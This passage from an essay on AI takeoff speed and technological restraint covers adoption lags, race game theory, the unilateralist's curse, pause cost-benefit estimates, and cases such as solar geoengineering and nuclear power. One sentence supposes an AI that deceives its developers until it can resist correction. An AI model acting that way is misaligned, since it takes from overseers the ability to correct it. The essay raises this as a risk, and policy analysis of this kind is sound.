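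Tom Davidson, a researcher who models takeoffs, reaches a similar timescale in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023). He measures the time from when AI could do 20% of human work, weighted by economic value, to when it could do all of it. He gives about a 25% chance that this takes under a year, 50% under three years and 80% under ten. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander adds that, on Davidson's central prediction, clearly superhuman AI would follow within another year. He compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but steep.

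Economic statistics could also give the warning late. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else, and argues that AI might barely affect the total until it is about to transform it. An invented example shows why. Let the AI part start at 1% of the economy and triple every year, while the rest grows by 3%:

| Year | AI part | Everything else | Growth of the whole economy that year |
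|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | |
| 1 | 3 | 102 | 5% |
| 2 | 9 | 105 | 9% |
| 3 | 27 | 108 | 19% |
| 4 | 81 | 111 | 42% |
| 5 | 243 | 115 | 86% |
| 6 | 729 | 118 | 137% |

Output more than doubles between years 1 and 5, and first doubles within one calendar year in year 6, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. But a government that waited for growth to reach 19% would act at the end of year 3, two years before year 6 begins. The unprepared country in the earlier example needs two years to respond, so it would have no time to spare. If it had watched the AI part instead, it would have seen the same tripling from the first year.

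### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect slow adoption to delay AI's effects, however AI itself improves. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that people will adopt AI as they adopted electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal technologies despite their importance. They argue against thinking of AI as a separate species or a superintelligence in the making. After a better method is invented, someone has to turn it into a product, and organisations have to change how they work before they gain much from it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that use lags decades behind invention where mistakes can be deadly. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years after the first central power station, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work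 around the motors.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep the central claim that human and organisational change will set the pace. They call AI transformative, a word the 2025 essay had already used for normal technologies. The change is that they now expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and say they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to run regular tests for early signs of it. They also criticise people who want to preserve existing institutions as they are. If clinical trials hold up drugs that AI has discovered, for example, they would ask how to make the trials faster.

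The first tests by Kapoor and colleagues suggest that AI cannot yet do open-ended research. Expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on open-ended research and on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has advanced rapidly. METR's findings at Anthropic are consistent with this, because the clearest acceleration there was also on well-defined tasks. But the test results apply only to the models tested, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

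Slow adoption gives people time only if the danger depends on adoption. A hospital may need years to approve an AI system, but a criminal can use one the day it appears. AI companies can also adopt their own tools immediately, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Delays in hospitals and courts therefore need not slow the improvement of AI. The same habits that delay the use of AI can also delay the response to it. Kapoor and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They assume powerful models will be widely available, and want society to become resilient enough to withstand misuse. Building that resilience also takes time, as the long queue of unrepaired software flaws in 2026 showed.

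Yudkowsky agrees that regulation will keep AI out of much of the economy. Alexander reports that he even thinks the world could end before ordinary people can buy driverless cars. To Yudkowsky, slow adoption is a reason to expect less warning, even though it seems to support Christiano's optimism. Christiano expects weaker AI to change the economy visibly before stronger AI arrives. If firms and governments are slow to use the weaker AI, the four-year doubling, one of the signals he is counting on, may never come.

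### Learning by release

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in 2023 that society needs to be introduced to powerful AI in stages. If a company releases systems as it develops them, people can find out what each one does well and badly, and governments can write rules from experience. They wouldn't get that experience if the company kept everything secret until it had something extraordinary.

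*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that small steps between systems might help because people could coordinate once the danger was clearer. Researchers could also use each generation to help make the next one safe, for example by using GPT-5 to help align GPT-6, which is more likely to work if the two are not too far apart. A large jump could take AI beyond the safety measures and rules in place at the time. A drawback of slow progress, according to the essay, is that it would probably put powerful models in more hands, since no company would be far ahead.

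Altman also thought that building AGI sooner could make the takeoff slower. If computing power builds up for decades while methods lag behind, someone who finds the right method can immediately run it on an enormous scale. Starting early leaves less unused hardware available when that method is found. But this argument weakens as AI companies build more data centres, because a new method could run on that hardware.

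The best evidence for learning by release is ChatGPT, which OpenAI made public in November 2022. Within about a year, Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety, and European negotiators had agreed rules for general-purpose models in a law first proposed before most people had heard of such models. Public experience of the technology changed politics in a way that years of argument had not. But the release also shortened the time governments had to decide what to do, because it convinced investors and rival companies that there was money to be made.

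People can learn from a release only what the released system can do. They can discover that a chatbot invents facts, and its maker can correct the next version. They can't safely learn this way about an AI that deceives its developers until it is strong enough to resist them, because the developers might have no chance to correct it after the first clear failure. Learning from releases also depends on public systems keeping up with private ones, but by late 2026 people were adapting to models that Anthropic had already surpassed.

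## The view that a new technology cannot be given up

If people can't adapt to AI as fast as it improves, they could try to slow it down or stop it. Many people think this is impossible for any powerful technology, and they usually give several reasons at once: nobody can unlearn how to make something, another inventor will carry on if one abstains, rivals will race for the advantage, a single defector can spoil any agreement, and everything possible gets built in the end. Some of these reasons would show, at most, that a technology will exist one day, while others would show that nobody can hold it back even for a few years. The second claim is much stronger, and it is the one that matters to anyone who wants more time to respond.

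### Nobody can unlearn it

A government can scrap every missile it owns, but its engineers will still know how to build them. Bostrom (2009) argues in *The Future of Humanity* that useful information tends to accumulate, so each generation starts from a more advanced position than the last. He accepts that some regions have stagnated or gone backwards for long periods, but thinks the overall pattern is unmistakable.

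People have occasionally lost important knowledge. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, mentions a Greek computing device of the second century BC, which nobody matched for well over a thousand years, and Roman concrete, which builders could not reproduce for nearly two thousand years. But few people ever knew how to make these things, and they had no printing presses or internet to spread the instructions. There is little reason to hope that the world will forget how to train AI.

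If nobody can unlearn a technology, a country that renounces it can return to it later, and so can its rivals. Any agreement to stop would then have to guard permanently against *breakout*, a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to stop. But this applies only to technologies people already know how to make, and superintelligence may or may not be one of them. If today's methods need only more compute to produce it, people already have the essential knowledge, and a halt would have to rely on controlling the chips. If it needs ideas that nobody has had yet, people can still choose not to look for them.

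### Someone else will discover it

On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical device. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 cases in which two or more people had independently invented or discovered the same thing. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor, according to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes the sociologist Robert Merton's broader hypothesis that all discoveries are in principle "multiples", even those that only one person appears to have made.

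A list of independent discoveries does not show how common they are. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy found that researchers have about a 2 to 3% chance of losing the race to publish a typical scientific paper. If a researcher gave up on an idea, and the chance of someone else publishing it was 2 to 3% every year, there would be a 54 to 67% chance that nobody else published it within twenty years. But more scientists work on problems that they can see are important. If the yearly chance is 10%, the chance that nobody else publishes the idea within twenty years falls to 12%.

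Major inventions do seem to attract many people. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* examined about 190 important inventions made between 1800 and 1970. More than one inventor had described or worked on 105 of them, and in 72 cases more than one had succeeded or nearly succeeded. The list has an unavoidable bias, though, because it leaves out things people could have invented but never did, which would lower these proportions.

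The evidence shows that one scientist or company that abstains from important work will gain the world very little time. Everyone in the industry can see that more capable AI is important, so this applies to any single AI company. It doesn't follow that nothing would change if all the companies abstained together. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called discoveries "virtually inevitable" only when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and a fair number of investigators are paying attention to the problem. A ban can't remove the knowledge, but it can remove much of the attention by taking away the money and careers that draw people to a problem.

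Communities of capable people can leave a subject alone even without a ban. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians worked in partial isolation and developed different specialities. Clancy says that the American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in the country who might know the answer. When the isolation ended, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems.

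### Rivals will race for it

Bell and Gray were competing for a patent, and the pressure to continue is much greater when the prize is military or economic power. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge thought this pressure was irresistible. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that if superhuman AI is possible, it will come even if every government understands the threat and is in deadly fear of it. He argued that every advance in automation gives such an advantage that "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will get them first".

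Bill Joy's call for relinquishment in 2000 drew two well-known replies along these lines. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More thought it was a fantasy that six billion people would agree to give up technologies with huge medical and military benefits. He pointed out that nuclear weapons had spread even though they are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He argued that if the responsible countries alone held back, they would disarm themselves and leave the technology to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technology faster.

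The inventor Ray Kurzweil agreed that giving up a broad field would be "economic suicide". Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, used the example of nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms. It comes from many projects that make things smaller for different reasons, so there is no single effort to stop. A ban, he argued, would drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would do it. But he supported "fine-grained" relinquishment, which means giving up particular dangerous designs while the field continues. He endorsed a guideline that nanotechnologists not build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. In a related design, each machine would have to get its copying instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them.

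Kurzweil concedes a lot by accepting that people can forgo a technology. He disagrees with Joy about how much of it they can forgo. The Extropy Institute reply also allows for giving up inherently dangerous methods where safer ones exist. With AI, it is hard to find a design narrow enough to give up. A manufacturer can still sell a tiny machine that doesn't copy itself, but an AI company can't so easily leave out general ability, because that is what its customers pay for.

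### The race as a game

Whether rivals must race depends on what each stands to gain and lose. Suppose two countries must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If one wins the race safely, it scores 10 and the other scores −10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If there is a catastrophe, both score −100, whoever was ahead.

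On one possible view of the danger, the chance of catastrophe is 2% if one country races alone and 5% if both race, because they will be in more of a hurry. On another, the chances are 10% and 15%. The table gives each country's average score, rounded to whole numbers, with A's first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lower danger: A holds back | 0, 0 | −12, 8 |
| Lower danger: A races | 8, −12 | −5, −5 |
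| Higher danger: A holds back | 0, 0 | −19, −1 |
| Higher danger: A races | −1, −19 | −15, −15 |

An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices where neither country can do better by changing only its own choice. When the danger is lower, A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 8 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −5 instead of −12 if B races. B is in the same position, so mutual racing is the only equilibrium, even though both countries would prefer the 0 they would each get if both held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, and people usually have this game in mind when they say a race is unavoidable.

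When the danger is higher, A still does better to race if B is racing, but it no longer gains by racing alone, so mutual restraint is also an equilibrium. Which equilibrium the countries reach depends on trust. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that B will do the same. A country that wants to hold back may therefore race because it can't see what its rival is doing, and reliable inspection could lead it to hold back instead.

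Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if neither side gains by racing alone. Countries can meet this condition even when they think the danger is low. In the lower-danger game, a penalty of more than 8 for breaking an agreement would be enough if it were certain to be imposed. If the danger is very high, neither country gains by racing, whatever the other does. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is still 10% when one country races alone but over 19% when both do. Then A does better to hold back even if B is already racing, because the added danger would outweigh the gain from joining in.

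Vinge's prediction looks less secure because governments in deadly fear of superintelligence would not be playing the lower-danger game. Vinge also argues that nobody could keep such a machine confined, so it is unclear what a country would gain by building one first. His argument works better for the advances in automation that lead up to superintelligence. Each is profitable and probably safe, and nobody can tell which one will go too far. Countries could face the lower-danger game at every stage and reach the catastrophe without ever facing the higher-danger one.

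"Racing to the precipice", a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how such a race affects safety. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of caution, *s*, between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus caution wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. The teams' enmity, *e*, is how much they mind losing, from 0, where they are as happy with a rival's safe AI as with their own, to 1, where they consider a rival's victory as bad as a catastrophe.

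When everyone can see everyone else's skill, the leading team's caution depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ:

*s* = Δ / *e* (up to a maximum of 1)

If the leader were any more careful than this, the runner-up would do better to cut corners and overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, the leader's AI has a 30% chance of being safe. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance rises to 60%. Adding teams increases the danger because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. This complicates the case for AI companies being open about their progress, though knowing that a rival has stopped is different from knowing that it is close behind.

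Every team in this model is already racing, and none can agree with the others to stop. So the model helps explain why a race would be dangerous, but it can't show that one is inevitable.

### It takes only one

Agreement between two countries is hard enough, and many technologies have dozens of possible developers. In a 2016 paper, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described what they called the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose several laboratories could each publish a discovery that would in fact do more harm than good. All of them want to do the right thing, but each has a 5% chance of misjudging the discovery and publishing it. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one of *N* laboratories publishes is 1 − 0.95^*N*:

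| Laboratories that could publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 30 | 79% |

The most optimistic laboratory decides for everyone, even when no laboratory is greedy or malicious. The more laboratories there are, the more likely the most optimistic one is to be wrong.

Something like this happened in 1939. Leo Szilard asked other physicists to keep quiet about experiments relevant to a nuclear chain reaction, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris published its results, and Szilard's colleagues in New York then saw little point in staying silent. The following year, American physicists set up a committee to hold back sensitive papers, which worked much better. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a similar remedy, in which people who could act alone discuss their reasons first or defer to the group's judgement.

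The curse is therefore a good argument against relying on each developer's private judgement. The threat it poses to a halt on AI depends on how many developers could break the halt. Only a handful of companies can build the leading systems today, but better algorithms and chips keep making it cheaper to train a system of any given ability. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that restrictions strong enough to prevent explosive economic growth would generally need lasting global coordination, and perhaps control over many scattered developers, which "might be infeasible". A halt could still begin, but it might have five developers to watch at first and fifty ten years later, which limits how long it could last.

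### Everything possible gets built in the end

Bostrom gave the most careful version of this idea in *The Future of Humanity* and called it the *technological completion conjecture*. The conjecture is that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, if one route to a capability is blocked, people will find another, or general progress will make the neglected route require very little effort.

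Bostrom deliberately calls the claim a "conjecture" and describes two ways it could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for anyone ever to reach. Or it might depend on a single technology that people could develop but never do, even as they continue to develop others. Permanent restraint would be an example of the second, so using the conjecture to prove that permanent restraint is impossible would assume the conclusion.

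Even if true, the conjecture is less discouraging than it sounds. Bostrom notes that people may obtain a capability and not use it. He also accepts that they can get some capabilities sooner by funding them first, and that the order in which technologies arrive may affect the results. The conjecture sets no date, so it would still be true if people built superintelligence in the year 3000, after a thousand years of learning how to control it.

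### Determinism and selection

The view that a new technology cannot be given up is a narrower form of *technological determinism*, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adjust. Philosophers and historians argued about determinism long before AI became powerful. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in 1954 that modern people adopt the most efficient method available almost automatically, without really choosing it. The economist Robert Heilbroner argued in 1967 that inventions come in a rough sequence because each depends on earlier ones. But he thought determinism applied mainly to a particular period, when capitalism had set technical change loose and governments had not yet learned to control it. The political theorist Langdon Winner described in 1977 how people adjust their goals to suit the machines they have. Heilbroner and Winner were describing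 a failure of control, which better politics might correct.

The historian Leo Marx objected that treating technology as an independent force relieves citizens of difficult decisions. "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen," he wrote in a passage Schneider quotes in *Shells and peripherals*.

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism in which people still make those decisions. Societies can refuse a useful technology, but those that do may lose wars and markets to those that adopt it. After enough rounds of competition, most of the surviving societies are adopters. In a shorter chapter, also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom describes the same process. When one country stopped its growth, others kept growing until they could invade it or force it to reform. He makes an exception for a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, because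 it would have no outside competitor. A treaty that bound every country able to build a certain technology might also remove outside competition, but only for that technology.

Selection explains why a country can rarely refuse a decisive technology for centuries while its rivals use it. It is less useful for predicting whether a refusal can last ten years, because states and companies usually take a long time to fall. AI may be an exception if its advantages grow very quickly, but the argument then depends mostly on that speed.

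### Eventually is not the same as now

An essay from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, combines most of these ideas. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way. As evidence, they cite simultaneous inventions and the similarities between Spain and the Aztec empire, which both had irrigation, street grids, currency and professional armies after developing separately for more than 10,000 years. They also list failed attempts at control, including America's restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years.

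Barnett and colleagues have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable". An engineer who believes that someone will automate all work anyway has one less reason to turn the job down. Two of the three, Erdil and Besiroglu, were more cautious in their 2023 paper, where they put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth this century at about even and named regulation as one thing that might prevent it.

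Barnett and colleagues deal with apparent counterexamples by narrowing their claim. They argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas instead, and could leave human cloning alone because it would take decades to bring any advantage. On their account, nobody can prevent a technology that offers quick and overwhelming benefits and has no substitute. Drago, who also runs an AI company, calls this unfalsifiable, because anything people manage to hold back can be dismissed as not decisive enough. That is a little unfair, since one can judge beforehand whether a technology has substitutes and how soon it would bring benefits. AI does look like the kind of technology Barnett and colleagues have in mind. Kulveit objects instead that they don't consider that humanity could become better at coordinating.

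The more serious problem is that they accept that barriers can delay a technology, yet write that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it. That leaves out slowing everyone down. Even if someone will build a technology eventually, it does not follow that nobody can delay it, and a delay may be all that people need. The unprepared country in the earlier example was six months late, so a halt that lasted just one year before collapsing would have given it six months to spare.

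People who use the permanence of knowledge or the completion conjecture to argue against a pause make this mistake, because neither implies a particular date. Determinists also make it when they go from the long run to the next decade. The argument from simultaneous discovery rests on a different mistake, which is to assume that because one abstainer can't stop a technology, everyone abstaining together couldn't either. The arguments from competition and from a single defector don't depend on either mistake. If rivals would race whatever the danger, or if one of many developers were sure to break ranks at once, even a short halt would fail. Whether they would depends on how dangerous they think the technology is, how many of them there are and how well they can check on one another, all of which vary between technologies.

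Barnett and colleagues argue against delay because they expect full automation to bring great wealth and medical cures that could lengthen billions of lives. Kurzweil and the Extropy Institute made similar appeals on behalf of the sick. These benefits matter, but they are reasons not to hold AI back, and nobody would need such reasons if holding it back were impossible. Barnett and colleagues also observe that human cloning has been feasible for only about one generation, which they consider too short to prove much about permanent restraint. But a one-generation delay for AI would be longer than most of the response times anyone has proposed.

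## The view that technologies can be held back

Most defenders of restraint argue that people have often slowed or limited valuable technologies because they feared the consequences, and that they could do the same with AI. Few think the world could refuse a useful technology forever.

### From relinquishment to brakes

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) made one of the more sweeping proposals for relinquishing technology. It would cover research as well as products, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". Joy worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He thought that, unlike nuclear weapons, their products could copy themselves, so one mistake might spread without limit. He also thought small groups could make them, because the work required knowledge but no rare materials or large factories. He rejected defences because he thought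 they would be just as dangerous. For example, he pointed out that a proposed immune system of tiny machines, meant to protect the natural world from dangerous replicators, might attack the natural world itself.

Joy's precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. By his account, the United States realised that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so inventing them would arm its enemies. The same reasoning would apply to an AI model that others could steal. The precedent is less encouraging than Joy made it sound, since the Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed and then ran a huge secret programme. Joy did warn that verification gets harder the more a forbidden activity looks like a legitimate one, so commercial technologies would need inspection on an unprecedented scale, and companies would have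 to accept less secrecy.

Joy's argument has a tension in it, because if any small group with the right knowledge could build something catastrophic, a ban would have to reach every such group. AI has so far turned out differently, because the leading systems need enormous data centres that only a few companies can afford. For now, that makes AI easier to restrain than the technologies Joy imagined.

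*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) makes the more modest proposal of slowing AI down, which could mean anything from cutting research funding to halting particular kinds of system until someone can show they are safe. Grace had noticed that people who feared AI would spend fifteen years trying to design a perfectly safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. Much of what she proposes needs no treaty, since researchers can refuse to do the work and countries with the same worries may pass similar laws without negotiating. She points out that people all over the world avoid eating sand simply because they can see it is a bad idea. If AI were sure to kill whoever built it, good information might likewise be enough to stop people building it. But an AI that is only probably dangerous might make its owner very rich, an incentive that doesn't exist for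 eating sand. Grace accepts that few people are certain of disaster, so she relies more on stigma, local regulation and communication between rivals when the danger is uncertain.

She also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria growing, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This delay happened without anyone trying to hold penicillin back. Deliberate restrictions can also cause long delays. Grace's examples include an American ban, from the 1970s to the 2000s, on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

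Joy complained in 2000 that the world was entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants to build the brakes before deciding whether to use them. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he argues that making AI safe takes time and that there may not be enough of it. Anyone who accepts that there may not be enough time but opposes every means of stopping AI development is, in effect, planning to die if there isn't. People can support building brakes while unsure how dangerous AI is. Building them early would also shorten the response time R.

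Delaying AI would also do harm, which Carlsmith tries to estimate. He assumes that safe superintelligence would prevent most deaths. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so the average person would have a 0.75% chance of dying during a year's delay. He also assumes a 0.1% chance each year that some other disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation's future. On these figures, a year's delay is worthwhile to someone who cares mainly about future generations if it reduces the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would need a reduction of about 1 percentage point.

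Suppose a pause reduces the risk from 20% to 15% in its first year, to 12% in its second and to 11.8% in its third. The first two years are clearly worthwhile, but the third is worthwhile only to someone who gives great weight to future generations. This counts against keeping AI stopped until somebody proves it safe, because waiting longer does little to reduce the risk, even though 11.8% is still terrible. Carlsmith thinks the early years of a pause would easily be worthwhile. Bostrom, in a 2026 analysis that counts only the interests of people already alive, also finds that a short delay could be worthwhile, but generally no more than a few years.

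Holding back AI could also do harm. An authority strong enough to stop AI development everywhere might become dangerously powerful, which is Carlsmith's greatest worry. Democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about national laws that would require companies to convince an independent regulator that their next system is safe, as aircraft makers already do. Agreements between rival countries look much harder, and Carlsmith expects better algorithms would probably limit a halt to years rather than decades.

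### Technologies that nobody remembers

If people have rarely managed to hold back valuable technologies, there is less reason to expect attempts to restrain AI to work. Maas thinks the historical record makes restraint look rarer than it was. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas argues that people remember the weapons states built and the treaties that failed to stop them, but pay little attention to weapons that were planned and never built. Some abandoned projects left no public record at all. When historians find one, they may assume that it would never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if they had thought it might.

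Historians could greatly underestimate how often governments give up technologies if they know about fewer of the ones that were dropped. For example, governments might consider 100 dangerous technologies, build 40 and drop 60. If historians know about all 40 but only ten of the dropped ones, they will conclude that governments dropped one in five, when the true figure is three in five.

The main objection to Maas's survey is that governments drop many projects because they are too expensive or don't work. Suppose 54 of the 60 dropped technologies could never have worked. Then governments held back only six of the 46 workable ones, or 13%, which is even lower than the historians' mistaken figure. When records are lost, we don't know the reasons for a decision or even that it was made. So Maas is probably right that there are more unbuilt technologies than we know of, but that doesn't tell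 us how many of them people chose not to build.

Several of Maas's examples are open to this objection. Cost helped to end the nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to their unmanly image, but their poor batteries are a more obvious explanation. The history of English sawmills is better evidence that something other than cost can stop a technology. For centuries, inventors and investors neglected mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them, and they needed to be sure of their legal position before they spent money.

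Maas concedes that in some cases people seem to have held back because they believed the technology was unworkable or too costly, and in others because of political infighting. That leaves what Maas calls "a few" cases in which they held back because of the risks, their treaty commitments, their country's reputation or public pressure. In *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, a version of the essay for an online forum, Maas adds that he does not yet think restraint is warranted as a strategy for AI. A handful of cases in which the technology clearly had great value would be stronger evidence that technologies can be held back than a list of 160 candidates.

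### Three valuable technologies

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for such cases. A technology qualifies if someone had good reason to expect a large benefit from it but did not pursue it because of harms that would fall mainly on others. This should exclude technologies that were useless. Jeffrey Heninger wrote the project's first three case studies, which all appeared in March 2023 under the title *Resisted Technological Temptation*. The dates below come from AI Impacts' index of cases, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

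| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Who held back | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Every country | 1974, the year of an early proposal |
| Nuclear power | Up to tens of billions of dollars and tens of thousands of lives a year | Some countries, including the United States, Italy and Germany | 1964 in the United States, 1987 in Italy, 2011 in Germany |
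| Human challenge trials | Trillions of dollars and at least 100,000 lives, for COVID-19 alone | Ethics committees and regulators | 1974 |

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the most widely discussed method, aircraft would spread tiny particles through the stratosphere. AI Impacts puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, so each dollar might prevent about a thousand dollars of climate damage. But the benefit would be spread over the whole world, so a large country acting alone would gain only around $10 billion a year, at most a hundredth of the total. An oil company would gain little or nothing, and a coastal city could build flood defences for the same money or less. The incentive that any one of them resisted was therefore much smaller than the value the world went without.

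Scientists were the first to hold back on geoengineering. Until 2006 they published only one or two papers a year on it, because most of them considered it taboo. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel prize-winning chemist, wrote one, and by 2009 there were more than fifty a year. Outdoor tests remained rare. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, so governments seldom funded research on it, and environmental groups campaigned against individual experiments. Researchers tried twice between 2010 and 2023 to test stratospheric particles outdoors, but neither test went ahead. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) describes how a city council unanimously rejected another kind of outdoor test. The climate scientist Katharine Ricke told Undark that people worry about what such experiments "will lead to next and next and next".

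Large countries seem unwilling to use geoengineering until tests have measured its risks. Opponents block those tests partly on the grounds that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe. As long as both sides hold these positions, the risks will stay unmeasured and large countries will keep holding back.

Some entrepreneurs have gone ahead. According to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*, the start-up Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Baja California in April 2022, hoping they would burst and the gas would begin to cool the planet. A few balloons are far too small to have any noticeable effect. But the launch shows a weakness in this kind of restraint, which works best on scientists who need grants, permits and the respect of their colleagues. CleanTechnica (2026) reported in June that scientists had warned of "poorly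 planned, unmanaged, uncoordinated injections".

Scientific opinion may be shifting too. Kaufman (2025), in *Who's Ready to Think About Blocking Out the Sun?*, reports that scientists are becoming more open to geoengineering as climate forecasts get worse, although more than forty experts warned in September 2025 that it was extremely unlikely to work and would probably have dangerous consequences. No government has yet tried to cool the planet this way, 52 years after the 1974 proposal.

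It's too early to say whether the restraint has done good. AI Impacts considers the risks of geoengineering much smaller than those of unchecked climate change, but the forty experts dispute this. Not using geoengineering has probably done little harm so far, since most of the estimated benefit lies decades ahead. Blocking small experiments is harder to defend, because they could help settle who is right.

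Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* questions even research into the technology. It argues that people want geoengineering ready for an emergency, but no clear threshold would mark the start of one. That is a good reason to be careful about using geoengineering but a weaker reason not to study it, especially as people have been accidentally cooling the planet for decades with sulphur pollution, which reflects sunlight. Skeptical Science attributes about a quarter of the warming between 2007 and 2024 to cuts in that pollution.

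### Nuclear power

Countries with similar technology have made opposite choices about nuclear power. France turned to it after the oil crisis of 1973, without a public or parliamentary debate, and now gets about 70% of its electricity from it. Italy voted against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later Italian government called this a terrible mistake that had cost more than €50 billion. It planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011, shortly after the accident at Fukushima in Japan.

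Germany also responded to Fukushima by deciding to close its plants, and shut the last of them in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate of what it cost to close about half of them:

- $1.6 billion a year in extra operating costs
- $1.8 billion a year in climate damage
- 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution

The benefit, in less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was worth about $0.2 billion a year.

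The United States never decided to give up nuclear power. In the 1960s its Atomic Energy Commission planned a thousand plants by 2000, according to *The axis of US decline*. But protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in 1964, and their local campaigns grew into national organisations. Regulators also kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. By 2023, only two reactors begun after 1978 had been completed or were starting up. AI Impacts can't tell whether opponents of nuclear power intended this result or whether regulators had no reason to keep costs down. If nobody intended it, the American case is weak evidence that people can choose to hold a technology back.

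AI Impacts estimates the American loss by supposing that nuclear power replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. If nuclear power were $20 cheaper per megawatt-hour, the saving would be $16 billion a year, and cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 deaths. But this depends on American companies building reactors much more cheaply than they do now, for example at South Korean prices, which are about a quarter of American ones. If the reactors replaced natural gas instead of coal, there would be almost no direct saving, and they would prevent only about 2,000 deaths.

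Nuclear power may have cost too much, which would make it another example supporting the main objection to Maas. *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* points out that it never became much cheaper, while solar panels and batteries improved enormously. AI Impacts replies that reactors were becoming cheaper until about 1970, as builders gained experience. Then rules and protests reduced the number of new plants, so builders learned less and prices stayed high. If so, the restraint caused some of the cost that appears to explain it. South Korea kept building reactors and avoided the rise in costs, which supports this explanation.

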